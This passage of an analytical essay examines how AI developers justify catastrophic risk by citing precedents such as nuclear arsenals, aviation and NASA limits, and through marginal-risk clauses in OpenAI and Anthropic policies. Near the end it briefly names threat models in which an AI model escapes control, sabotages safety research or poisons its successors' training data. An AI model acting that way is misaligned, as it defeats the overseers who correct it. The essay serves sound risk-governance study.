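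This seems right about groceries. But Binik sets the limit using only the daily lives of children who are faring well, because if the lives of children in a war zone counted, researchers could use the dangers of war to justify equally dangerous experiments. This restriction is sensible, but it means someone has to decide which lives contain acceptable risks before using those lives as a standard. Binik also rejects the simplest defence of the rule, that a child in a study is merely swapping one risk for another. A child who takes an experimental drug and then goes cycling may face both risks at once.

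Explicit safety limits deserve more respect than habits do. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that American limits for nuclear plants and other critical systems came largely from broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts, and that AI companies should not replace them with their own. When officials have to state a limit and defend it in public, critics have a chance to find its faults. This is a good reason to take the limits on reactors seriously, but it doesn't justify risks for which nobody ever set a limit.

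Another reply is that society can tolerate too little risk as well as too much. The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 activities, but estimated deaths from non-nuclear electric power at about a twentieth of the technical estimate. Voters who felt the same way might have pushed their government towards coal, the kind of harmful double standard that Zeckhauser and Viscusi criticise. Similarly, caution about untested vaccines makes sense in ordinary years, but in a pandemic waiting can be the deadlier option.

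Finding that past tolerance was mistaken therefore doesn't settle whether a new risk should face a stricter or looser limit. Society appears to have been too lax about global catastrophes, based on the American cost-benefit figures and the incentives that Lipsitch and his co-authors describe. But Wiener warns that badly chosen precautions against one catastrophe could increase the risk of another.

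### When acceptance is good evidence

People's tolerance of a risk is evidence that it is worth taking, to the extent that they would have refused it if it were not. Suppose they would tolerate a risk worth taking 95% of the time and one not worth taking 90% of the time, because they can do little about either. Someone who was 50% confident that a risk was worth taking should become about 51% confident on learning that people tolerate it. If people would instead tolerate a risk not worth taking only 10% of the time, the same observation should raise that confidence to about 90%.

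Acceptance is therefore good evidence when the following conditions hold:

1. The people who face the risk know roughly how large it is and what they get in return.
2. They could avoid or reduce it at a cost they can bear.
3. Their objections would make a difference to the decision.
4. Those who decide bear a fair share of the harm.
5. Experience would reveal a serious mistake in time to correct it.

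Few risks fully meet all five conditions. Driving meets them fairly well, though pedestrians and children have less choice than drivers, and the League members underestimated its death toll by almost half. The conditions also have to hold for the risk as it is now, because accepting a small arsenal or an early version of a technology does not mean accepting whatever replaces it.

Nuclear arsenals, which the AI company cites as a precedent, do badly on nearly every condition. Shulman and Thornley cite one estimate that a single type of crisis creates a 0.02% to 0.5% annual risk of war between the United States and Russia. If a specialist can only narrow the risk to within a factor of 25, ordinary citizens can hardly know how much risk they are accepting. They have also had to wait for governments to declassify accounts of accidents and false alarms.

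Most people live in countries without nuclear weapons and have no vote in the countries that have them. Even a nuclear power that gave up its own arsenal could not remove the risk posed by the others. Much of the harm from a nuclear war might fall on people who had no part in it. Some research suggests that smoke from burning cities would lower temperatures and rainfall enough to destroy most crops, and one estimate puts deaths from the resulting famine at 5.5 billion. Other researchers doubt the effects would be so severe. Shulman gives a lower estimate but still expects deaths in the billions.

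Experience has not tested the arrangement very well either. If the annual risk of a nuclear catastrophe is 0.2%, as in the running example, the chance of getting through 80 years without one is 85%. If the annual risk is 1%, the chance is still 45%. Because that outcome is less than twice as likely under the lower risk, it is some evidence for the lower figure, but not nearly enough to show whether the danger was tolerable.

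The governments that keep nuclear weapons treat the current danger as closer to what British regulators call "tolerable" than to satisfactory. They have negotiated treaties to limit their arsenals, and five of them have jointly declared that a nuclear war "must never be fought".

Nuclear arsenals may still be acceptable. They may prevent large conventional wars, and giving them up one country at a time may be more dangerous than keeping them. But these arguments depend on what nuclear weapons achieve, so the AI company cannot use them to justify a product that has no deterrent effect.

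## How the choice of precedent decides the answer

If nuclear arsenals are a poor precedent, the AI company can look for a better one. Regulators and engineers have set numerical limits on many deadly risks and have usually had to defend them in public. But the limits differ by factors of a million or more, so the company can often get the answer it wants by choosing which limit to cite.

Koessler and colleagues give examples from aviation and nuclear power. In the United States, the probability of a failure that stops an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

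The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Its 2025 article *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, in which a former ExxonMobil engineer speaks only for themselves, gives two more figures. NASA accepts up to a one in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly decided he would leave the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere, and so killing everyone, was higher than three in a million.

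The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020) lists societal limits, which cap the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least a given number of people. For accidents with 1,000 or more deaths, the British limit for transporting dangerous goods is 100,000 times as high as the Swiss one.

Suppose an AI system has a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing a tenth of humanity, making it ten times safer than the system in the running example. The last column compares that probability with each limit and ignores the units, as hasty comparisons often do.

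| Precedent | Limit | Unit | Does 1 in 10,000 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic aircraft failure, United States | 1 in 1 billion | Per flight-hour | No, 100,000 times too high |
| Death of a member of the public, British nuclear industry: "unacceptable" above | 1 in 10,000 | Per person per year, from one plant | Exactly at the limit |
| The same: "broadly acceptable" below | 1 in 1 million | Per person per year, from one plant | No, 100 times too high |
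| Death of the crew, NASA | 1 in 270 | Per mission | Yes, 37 times lower |
| Igniting the atmosphere, attributed to Compton | 3 in 1 million | For the whole project | No, 33 times too high |
| Dangerous goods accident with 1,000 or more deaths, Britain | 1 in 10,000 | Per year, for one community near a route or port | Exactly at the limit |
| The same, Switzerland | 1 in 1 billion | Per year, for 100 metres of road tunnel | No, 100,000 times too high |

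The company could announce that its system is 37 times safer than a space mission, and a critic could reply that it is 100,000 times more dangerous than an aircraft is allowed to be. Although the arithmetic is correct in both cases, the comparisons aren't meaningful because the numbers measure different things.

### Mismatched units

Part of the gap between Britain and Switzerland comes from the units. If N is the number of deaths, the British limit is 0.1/N a year and the Swiss limit is 0.001/N². Dividing one by the other gives

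(0.1/N) ÷ (0.001/N²) = 100N

The British limit is therefore 1,000 times as high for accidents with ten or more deaths and 100,000 times as high for accidents with 1,000 or more. But Swiss regulators apply their limit to each 100 metres of road tunnel, while British regulators apply theirs to a whole community. Ten kilometres of tunnel contain 100 such sections, which could together carry a one in 10 million risk each year of an accident with 1,000 or more deaths. That reduces the largest gap from 100,000 times to 1,000. The remaining gap seems to reflect a real difference in how strict the two rules are, although a tunnel and a community are not fully comparable.

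Even when one country's limit really is stricter than another's, its people may not live with less danger. *Harmonised risk criteria*, by a consultant at the risk-management company DNV, observes that Dutch limits look much stricter than British ones but that industrial plants impose similar actual risks in both countries. Anyone who cites the Dutch limit as proof of the risk Dutch people accept might therefore be badly wrong.

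The most tempting mistake for an AI company is to compare its risk with a limit that protects individuals. Such a limit does not account for how many people are exposed. In the example, each person's chance of death is one in 100,000 a year, because the catastrophe would kill one person in ten. That is a tenth of the maximum in the British nuclear industry. If 10,000 people lived near a plant and each faced the maximum risk, the expected number of deaths would be one a year. The AI system exposes eight billion people, so it causes 80,000 expected deaths a year.

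Regulators set societal limits partly because an individual limit does not reveal this problem. According to the Federal Railroad Administration report, the risk to the most exposed person can be low while the total is unacceptably high, because many people share it. People can also misuse societal limits. The AI system is exactly at the British limit for accidents with 1,000 or more deaths, but an accident with it would kill 800 million people. If we extend the British formula to that many deaths, the limit falls to one in 8 billion a year, and the system's risk is 800,000 times that limit. Nobody wrote the formula for disasters this large, and some regulators refuse to extend theirs. Hong Kong, for example, treats any accident with more than 1,000 deaths as unacceptable.

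An equally serious problem is that NASA's limit applies to one mission, while the AI system would impose its risk every year. After 37 years, the cumulative chance of catastrophe would reach one in 270, the full limit the company took from NASA.

The aviation limit can give opposite answers depending on how one converts it. A single aircraft that never landed would fly 8,760 hours a year, so its limit would be about nine in a million a year, and the AI system would be 11 times too dangerous. But suppose the world's airliners fly 80 million hours a year between them. The limit would then allow them 0.08 catastrophic failures a year, or one about every 12 years, and the AI system's probability would be 800 times lower. Whether the system passes depends on whether it resembles one aircraft or all of them. (It doesn't closely resemble either, since no air crash could kill 800 million people.)

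A per-use limit on risk is especially dangerous for a product that people use very often. If people ask a chatbot a billion questions a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion answers would permit about one catastrophe a day.

Spouge and Skjong (2015), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, warn that risk per hour can confuse people who add up activities of different lengths, and that risk per kilometre can mislead when some vehicles are much faster than others. Spaceflight is an extreme case. A crew that spends six months in orbit at 28,000 kilometres an hour travels about 120 million kilometres. At NASA's limit, the chance of death is about three in 100 billion per kilometre. An American who drives 20,000 kilometres a year with a one in 10,000 chance of dying faces a risk of five in a billion per kilometre. Risk per kilometre therefore makes space travel wrongly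 appear over 150 times safer than driving.

The railway report found a practical version of this problem. Some regulators divide the risk of moving dangerous goods by the length of the route, so a long route can pass while a short one fails, even if the same number of people are likely to die on each. A haulier could meet such a limit by taking a detour, because the permitted risk rises with every mile. The report therefore recommends judging the total risk for the whole route.

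The number of dangers a limit covers also matters. According to Koessler and colleagues, American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, but replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The permitted total hardly changed, from 90 to 100 in a million, but an AI company could make the old rule look about three times as strict as the new one by citing the limit for just one danger.

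### Compton's three in a million

Critics of AI companies favor the Compton figure because, unlike most risk limits, it concerns the end of humanity. Its history is less well established than its frequent use suggests. It comes from "The bomb – the end of the world?", an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, 14 years after the first atomic test. Buck had interviewed Compton, who led one of the bomb project's main laboratories.

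Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports Buck's account as a limit on the risk, with the project to go ahead only if calculations put the chance below three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports an estimate of the risk from the same interview, saying that Compton approved the test after calculating that the odds were "slightly less" than one in three million. That estimate is about nine times lower than the limit in Nautilus.

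It isn't clear that anyone calculated such a probability. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes scientists who worked on the problem and concluded that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. They had no obvious reason to give an event they thought impossible odds of three in a million.

Even if Buck's account is accurate, Compton's limit is an odd model of caution. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a three in a million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, compared with at most 120 for the Brookhaven collider. Compton also set the limit privately, in a secret project, for people who didn't know he was doing so. He might have defended it by pointing to the danger that Germany would build the bomb first, but an AI company would need a comparable reason to use his limit. The figure is more useful for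 arguing that AI companies fall short of even this standard than for deciding what the standard should be.

### Searching for a favourable precedent

Getting the units right does not solve the problem of choice. Suppose the company's analysts look at ten precedents, and each independently has a 20% chance of permitting the project. The chance that at least one permits it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

A critic who searches the same ten precedents for one that forbids the project is almost certain to find one, because the chance that all ten permit the project is about one in 10 million. Both sides can therefore expect to find support, and an audience that hears only the precedent each side chose will learn very little.

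Passing a comparison with a precedent is weaker evidence that a project is acceptable if the company chose the precedent after seeing the results. Suppose an acceptable project would pass any given comparison 50% of the time, and an unacceptable one 20% of the time. Someone who is 50% confident that a project is acceptable then learns that it passed. Her confidence should rise to 71% if the company committed to a single precedent before seeing the result, but only to 53% if it tried ten and reported the best, because nearly every project would pass at least one of the ten.

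Real precedents are rarely independent. Koessler and colleagues find that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may explain why so many of them set the limit for an individual's risk of death at one in a million a year. If all ten precedents were copies of one another, searching through them would not help the company, but their agreement would count as only one judgement.

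Forecasters face a similar problem when they estimate the new risk. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects "reference classes", groups of past events that might indicate how dangerous AI with superhuman general abilities will be. One class covers species that died out after a more intelligent species arrived, and another covers known threats to humanity, such as asteroids. Different ways of using these classes put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 between one in 10,000 and one in six. A company that could choose both the estimate and the limit could vary the estimate by a factor of more than 1,000 and the limit by a factor of more than a million.

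Critics of this method call it "reference-class tennis", since each side can keep responding with a new class. Freitas-Groff thinks the objection is informative but doesn't defeat the method. Some classes are more plausible than others, and listing them all shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low figure. The same is true of precedents. If the AI system looks acceptable only when compared with crewed spaceflight, its defenders have to explain why a risk to eight billion people should be judged like a risk to astronauts. It helps to replace the chosen precedent with another that fits at least as well and check whether the verdict changes.

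### Reactors and meteorites

The American nuclear industry made a famous comparison of this kind in the 1970s. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, was the first thorough attempt to calculate the probability of serious reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work for the American government. His team traced the chains of equipment failures and human errors that could melt a reactor's core, estimated the probability of each step, and then modelled where the radiation would go.

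The executive summary compared the risk from reactors with other dangers. With 100 reactors operating, the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people was about one in a million a year, roughly the same as the chance that a meteorite would kill that many. Aircraft crashes, fires and dam failures were all far more likely to do so. Supporters of nuclear power found the comparison very useful, and newspapers repeated it.

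The units matched better than in most such comparisons, because both figures were yearly chances for the whole country. But the chart counted only people who would die soon after the accident. In the team's worst case, radiation would kill about 3,300 people quickly and about 45,000 more through cancer over the following decades. A meteorite causes no such delayed deaths, so the chart left out most of the harm from the accident but none from the meteorite. Hansson's objection to comparing technologies with meteorites applies here too.

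After complaints from scientists and members of Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The *Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Lewis and colleagues, 1978) praised the method and recommended that regulators use it more. But the reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and they were certain that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. They also found that the executive summary described the full report poorly and had lent itself to misuse. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

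Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. The accident made the comparison with meteorites look complacent, but it supported the conclusion of Rasmussen's team that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the danger than the enormous pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators. Engineers could learn a great deal from the study about which parts of a reactor to fix, with almost no reliance on the meteorite comparison.

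### Advice on comparing risks

By the 1980s, companies were using such comparisons so often, and annoying so many people with them, that the chemical industry commissioned advice. Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (1988), a manual for chemical plant managers. They ranked comparisons by how acceptable they expected the public to find each one.

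In the manual's ranking, the best comparisons were between the same risk at two different times, between a risk and an official standard, or between different estimates of the same risk. Comparisons between doing something and not doing it, or between different solutions to the same problem, ranked second. Comparisons between unrelated risks, such as a plant's emissions and smoking or driving, ranked last, and the manual told managers to use them with extreme caution if at all. It illustrated the ranking with 14 statements a manager might make about a plant that released ethylene oxide, a gas that can cause cancer.

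Most of this is sensible, and the low rank of unrelated risks fits Hansson's argument that people choose between options. But the ranking was also a prediction about how people would react, and nobody had tested it. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1990) asked four groups of people how acceptable each of the 14 statements was. The answers did not correlate with the manual's ranking.

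People who live beside the plant and distrust its manager may react differently from people reading statements on paper, so the result does not prove that the ranking would fail in a real dispute. It does show that experts can be wrong about which comparisons the public will resent, but it does not show which comparisons are sound. People might readily accept a misleading comparison with driving, and their approval would not correct the units or supply a missing benefit.

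### Comparisons in the AI debate

Recent comparisons that urge caution about AI deserve the same checks as those that defend it. The engineer's article for MIRI starts with oil refineries, where the highest single risk that a well-run company routinely accepts is very roughly a one in 10,000 chance each year of one death. This is about the same as an average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. The article compares the refinery risk with a 5% to 10% chance of human extinction, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts, and concludes that a mature industry would halt operations at once.

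The units do not match, as the author admits, because the survey figure is the total risk from a whole field and the refinery figure is the yearly risk from one hazard. Suppose we correct for this generously by spreading a 5% risk over 50 years and dividing it equally among ten developers. Each developer's share is then about one in 10,000 a year, the same as the refinery's. But the developer would kill everyone rather than one worker, so its expected deaths would still be several billion times the refinery's, and the article's conclusion holds despite the mistake about units. The conclusion also holds if the precedent is NASA's limit for astronauts, who volunteer, because a 5% risk is more than 13 times that limit.

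The answer depends much more on the survey. At the bottom of Freitas-Groff's range, the total risk of extinction by 2070 would be one in 10,000, which is 1/37 of NASA's limit for a single mission but 33 times Compton's limit. Even then, spaceflight is a poor guide because of the number of people at risk, but a refinery's rules alone would not be enough to justify an immediate halt.

Other critics compile long lists of engineering risk limits for bridges, dams, tall buildings and aircraft, and point out that nearly all are far below the odds of extinction that AI researchers give. A long list is harder to cherry-pick than a single example, but it is still biased, because it can include only hazards for which somebody has written a limit. Alcohol, road traffic and nuclear war kill or could kill far more people than falling bridges do, and no regulator caps their total risk. Actual failure rates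 can also exceed written limits. The MIRI article notes that crewed launches have failed about 1% of the time, nearly three times NASA's limit per mission. A critic can reasonably answer that deliberate limits are better evidence than neglect, but should say that the list leaves out the neglected risks.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest recent set of expert estimates. It surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe,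 with the highest figure, 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. If companies and governments took pragmatic precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 at 5% or more.

Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group behind the study, says in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that in nuclear power or aviation "risks at that level would be treated as intolerable". The paper makes the same claim about many frameworks for governing risk.

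This comparison is less exact than it sounds. In the study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or an equally grave harm to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, and regulators still let people live on the American coast. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year. The experts were also judging a technology used worldwide, while nuclear and aviation limits apply to a single plant or an hour of flight.

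The figures may be too high. Experts rated only the risks they specialised in, and some had volunteered for the study, so they may have been unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those estimates are for catastrophes that kill about 800 million people, which should be much rarer.

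The 18 risks can't be combined into one number. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but these categories overlap, the experts did not estimate the joint probability, and the researchers warn against adding the figures together.

Thompson's conclusion still holds after a fairly harsh correction. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. If only a tenth of that concerns events with a million deaths or more, the risk of such an event is 0.2% a year. The British formula for dangerous goods, extended to a million deaths, allows one in 10 million a year for one community. Even if we multiplied that limit by 1,000 communities, the AI risk would be 20 times too high. One could bring the risk within the limit only by arguing that the experts are wrong by a large factor, which is possible, or that the benefits of AI justify a much looser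 limit. The comparison with nuclear power cannot settle either point.

A comparison that favours accepting a risk can use the right units and still fail when the precedent changes. The running example's comparison with nuclear arsenals uses matching units, since both figures are yearly chances of the same catastrophe. Bostrom's comparison with surgery is also careful about units, but surgeons operate on patients who have agreed to it. For people who have not agreed, a closer precedent is the rule that limits the risks of research with children to those of daily life, though that rule covers studies that don't benefit the children, and AI might benefit the people it endangers. Still, replacing the surgical precedent with the research one lowers the acceptable risk from a very high chance of death to about the risk of a trip to the shops.

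## When other developers' risks are taken as given

An AI company can avoid looking for a precedent by arguing that the danger will exist whatever it does. In the earlier example of a race, one company's systems carried an absolute risk of about 1%, but its marginal risk was only 0.2 percentage points, because rivals would have taken its customers if it had stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules for when they may reason this way.

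### Two company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles models that could help cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model has "High" capability if it would significantly increase existing risks of such harm, and "Critical" capability if it would introduce a new kind of risk. OpenAI commits to releasing a High model only after safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and to applying safeguards to a Critical model during development as well.

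The framework's marginal risk clause applies when a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI rigorously confirms that this has happened, it may lower its own required safeguards, but only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to back up the claim that they are stronger.

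OpenAI could weaken its safeguards considerably and still be more careful than a careless rival. Suppose its safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model and the rival's stop 90%. OpenAI could drop to 91% and still be the more careful of the two, while letting through nine times as many attempts as before. The condition on overall risk would rule this out unless most of those attempts would have succeeded on the rival's system anyway, so whether the change is allowed depends heavily on how OpenAI estimates that share.

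OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are good enough. The framework doesn't apply any of the clause's conditions to that judgement, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

Anthropic has made a larger change. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels.

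Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic explains that it used to promise to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did, but that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system.

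In exchange for this freedom, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, stating the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards. It also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from the industry as a whole.

If Anthropic decides that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve each report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside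 body that helps choose the board, must also explicitly approve the report.

This is a real check, but Anthropic does not define "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls in interpreting the policy. The officer is also one of the two people whose decision would need extra approval, and so has a large say in whether that approval is required.

### Why stopping alone might not help

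A careful company that stops can make the world more dangerous, so the policies have a rationale, even though they invite cynicism by letting companies do what they would profit from doing anyway.

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get help with a biological weapon from a company whose safeguards stop 99% of them, so ten succeed. The company decides that ten is too many and withdraws its model. If all 1,000 people turn to a rival whose safeguards stop only 90%, then 100 succeed. The withdrawal reduces the company's own absolute risk to zero, but 90 more people a year get instructions for a weapon.

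The company would also lose customers, and with them the money and computing power it needs to study advanced models. Its best safety researchers might leave for companies that still had such models. It might also have less influence over legislation, because it would no longer be a leading developer. A promise to keep absolute risk acceptable would require the company to stop even if it foresaw all of this. That should trouble people who care about preventing catastrophes rather than about who causes them.

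Most of the earlier objections to citing nuclear arsenals do not apply to this argument, but it depends on a prediction about what rivals would do.

### Five developers

Suppose five developers each create an independent 2% risk of catastrophe a year. By the rule for combining risks, the total is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

If one of them withdraws and the others carry on as before, the total is

1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%

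The withdrawal removes 1.8 percentage points of risk, or 92% of the developer's own 2%. It doesn't remove the full 2 points because in some years another developer would have caused a catastrophe anyway. So having four equally dangerous rivals barely reduces a developer's marginal risk. That risk would be small only if the rivals became more dangerous when the developer left.

| What the four rivals do after one developer leaves | Yearly risk from each | Total yearly risk | Change from 9.6% |
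|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down, because they have less competition | 1.8% | 7.0% | Down 2.6 points |
| Carry on as before | 2% | 7.8% | Down 1.8 points |
| Take over the developer's work | 2.5% | 9.6% | None |
| Take over its work and cut back on safety | 3% | 11.5% | Up 1.9 points |

A developer's withdrawal achieves nothing only if each rival's risk rises by a quarter, so that together the rivals replace all the risk the developer removed. In the earlier race, the company's executives assumed that rivals would replace about four-fifths of its risk. They might be right, but they would need evidence about those rivals, which a figure for the industry's total risk would not provide.

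Companies are most likely to forget the first row. A leading developer can make its rivals more dangerous by staying in the race, in which case its marginal risk is larger than its absolute risk. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes ways this happens, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Other developers use Anthropic's models to speed up their research and train their own models on the outputs. Ideas from Anthropic's research spread, and its commercial success attracts investment to the field. Mowshowitz adds that companies push harder when they are behind, and thinks this has had a large effect on OpenAI.

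Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and the answer may differ between companies. A small developer that copies the leaders puts little pressure on them, while a leader's departure might slow everyone down.

### When a rival's system is a real substitute

The answer also differs from one danger to another. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the absolute risks of different kinds that a company creates, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of each that would come back through other developers' systems if it withdrew, then for small risks

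marginal risk = a₁(1 − s₁) + a₂(1 − s₂) + …

Suppose that 1.2 percentage points of a company's 2% risk come from people misusing its model and 0.8 points come from the model escaping its control. If nine in ten of the successful misusers would have managed just as well with a rival's model, withdrawing the company's model prevents only 0.12 points of the misuse risk. But withdrawing it doesn't make a rival's model more likely to escape, so it prevents all 0.8 points of the escape risk. The company's marginal risk is therefore 0.92 points, almost half of its absolute risk. An executive who applied the nine-in-ten figure to the whole 2% would get 0.2 points, underestimating the marginal risk by a factor of more than four.

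The marginal argument is strongest for misuse, especially when the help a person needs is widely available. But it is unclear why the 1,000 people who moved from the careful company to the careless one were using the stricter system in the first place. If they didn't know the other system was easier to misuse, or didn't care enough to look, some might give up instead of switching. If they chose the stricter system because it was more capable, the rival's may not be good enough to help them.

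The most capable model has no full substitute until a rival catches up. Anthropic's policy distinguishes between helping people who have basic technical training make known chemical and biological weapons, and replacing the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to design new ones. Several companies' models might be able to do the first while only one can do the second. If rivals will match that model in six months, withdrawing it still prevents six months of risk, or about 1 percentage point for a model that carries a 2% risk per year. A company that is always six months ahead makes every new danger arrive six months sooner, which leaves everyone else that much less time to prepare.

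Many of the misalignment risks that Anthropic examines, in which a model works against what people want from it, occur inside a single company. A model might sabotage the safety research it is helping with, or poison the data used to train its successors. Another company's model cannot easily do this to Anthropic, so each developer that uses such models internally adds another way for something to go wrong.

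An important exception arises if all the developers train their models by similar methods, because the models may then share a flaw and fail together, like the two systems that relied on a single safety method. If one developer withdrew, the chance of at least one catastrophe would then fall only slightly. An executive could appeal to this, but the argument would be uncomfortable because it assumes that the company's safety work is no better than anyone else's, and Anthropic's main reason for staying in the race is that its safety work is better.

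### When everyone makes the same argument

Suppose five factories discharge waste into a lake, and the waste from any one of them is enough to kill all the fish. Each owner can truthfully say that closing their factory alone would save no fish. The five marginal effects add up to zero, even though the factories together killed all the fish.

This gives each owner a decent reason not to close alone, but no reason to oppose a rule that would make all five clean up. An owner who campaigned against such a rule would be helping to preserve the pollution he used as his excuse. So it makes sense that Anthropic has to report its efforts to promote regulation when it relies on marginal risk. Readers can then judge whether it is trying to change the situation it cites in its defence.

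Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking account of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Whether a risk is unavoidable depends on who is deciding. One company may have no power over the other four, but a government can set rules for all five. If it limited each of them to 0.2% a year, the total would fall from 9.6% to about 1%. If it instead excused each company because of what the others were doing, the total would stay at 9.6%. So a company can reasonably use the marginal argument in its own decisions, but should not expect it to persuade a regulator.

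Without regulation, developers can still promise to be careful if their rivals are. Anthropic makes some promises of this kind for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, again delaying if necessary.

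Neither promise applies when even one serious competitor is careless, which might be common. If there are four competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of taking strong precautions, the chance that all four do is 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they did, which is hard to get about a rival's unreleased models. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not promise to.

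Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The complaint seems fair, since somebody who took a job at Anthropic because it had promised to pause has lost something, even if the new policy is wiser. The change could also weaken rules elsewhere. GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

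Anthropic's defenders can reply that the earlier versions allowed for revision and warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A promise that a company would abandon as soon as it became expensive gives the public a false sense of security. It may be better for a company to say openly that it is running a risk it would not choose to run in a better-organised world. But the old promise had one advantage, because an unconditional promise to stop could reassure rivals that they would not lose the race by being careful. If five developers each wait for the others to be careful first, they could all wait indefinitely.

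Developers sometimes hold back on their own. OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it had paused parts of the development of a model called Astra after tests found significant progress in coding and hacking, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). A week later Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an internal model it did not plan to release, though it was not slowing development in general, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). We don't know whether either decision reduced the total risk, and Anthropic may have withheld Model 2 partly because it was built for specialised internal work. But competition evidently leaves companies some room to be careful.

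Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes this kind of restraint, in which one company puts safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the whole field, which requires some process to prevent a race to the bottom. The distinction is useful, but a company could use it as an excuse to wait for an agreement. In the five-developer example, each company has a reason to reduce its own risk before any agreement exists, because doing so lowers the total risk unless its rivals' risk rises by at least as much.

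### A moving baseline

A further problem appears when companies repeat the comparison, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, as it did under the argument of dominant risk. Suppose a developer may release a model if it raises the industry's total risk by no more than 10%. If the total starts at 1% a year, ten releases can take it to

1% × 1.1¹⁰ = 2.6%

Every developer has kept to the rule, and the risk is 2.6 times what it was at the start. If five companies each release two models a year, this takes one year. After two years the risk is 6.7 times the original. If the developers had measured every release against the world before the first release, they would have had to keep the total risk at or below 1.1%.

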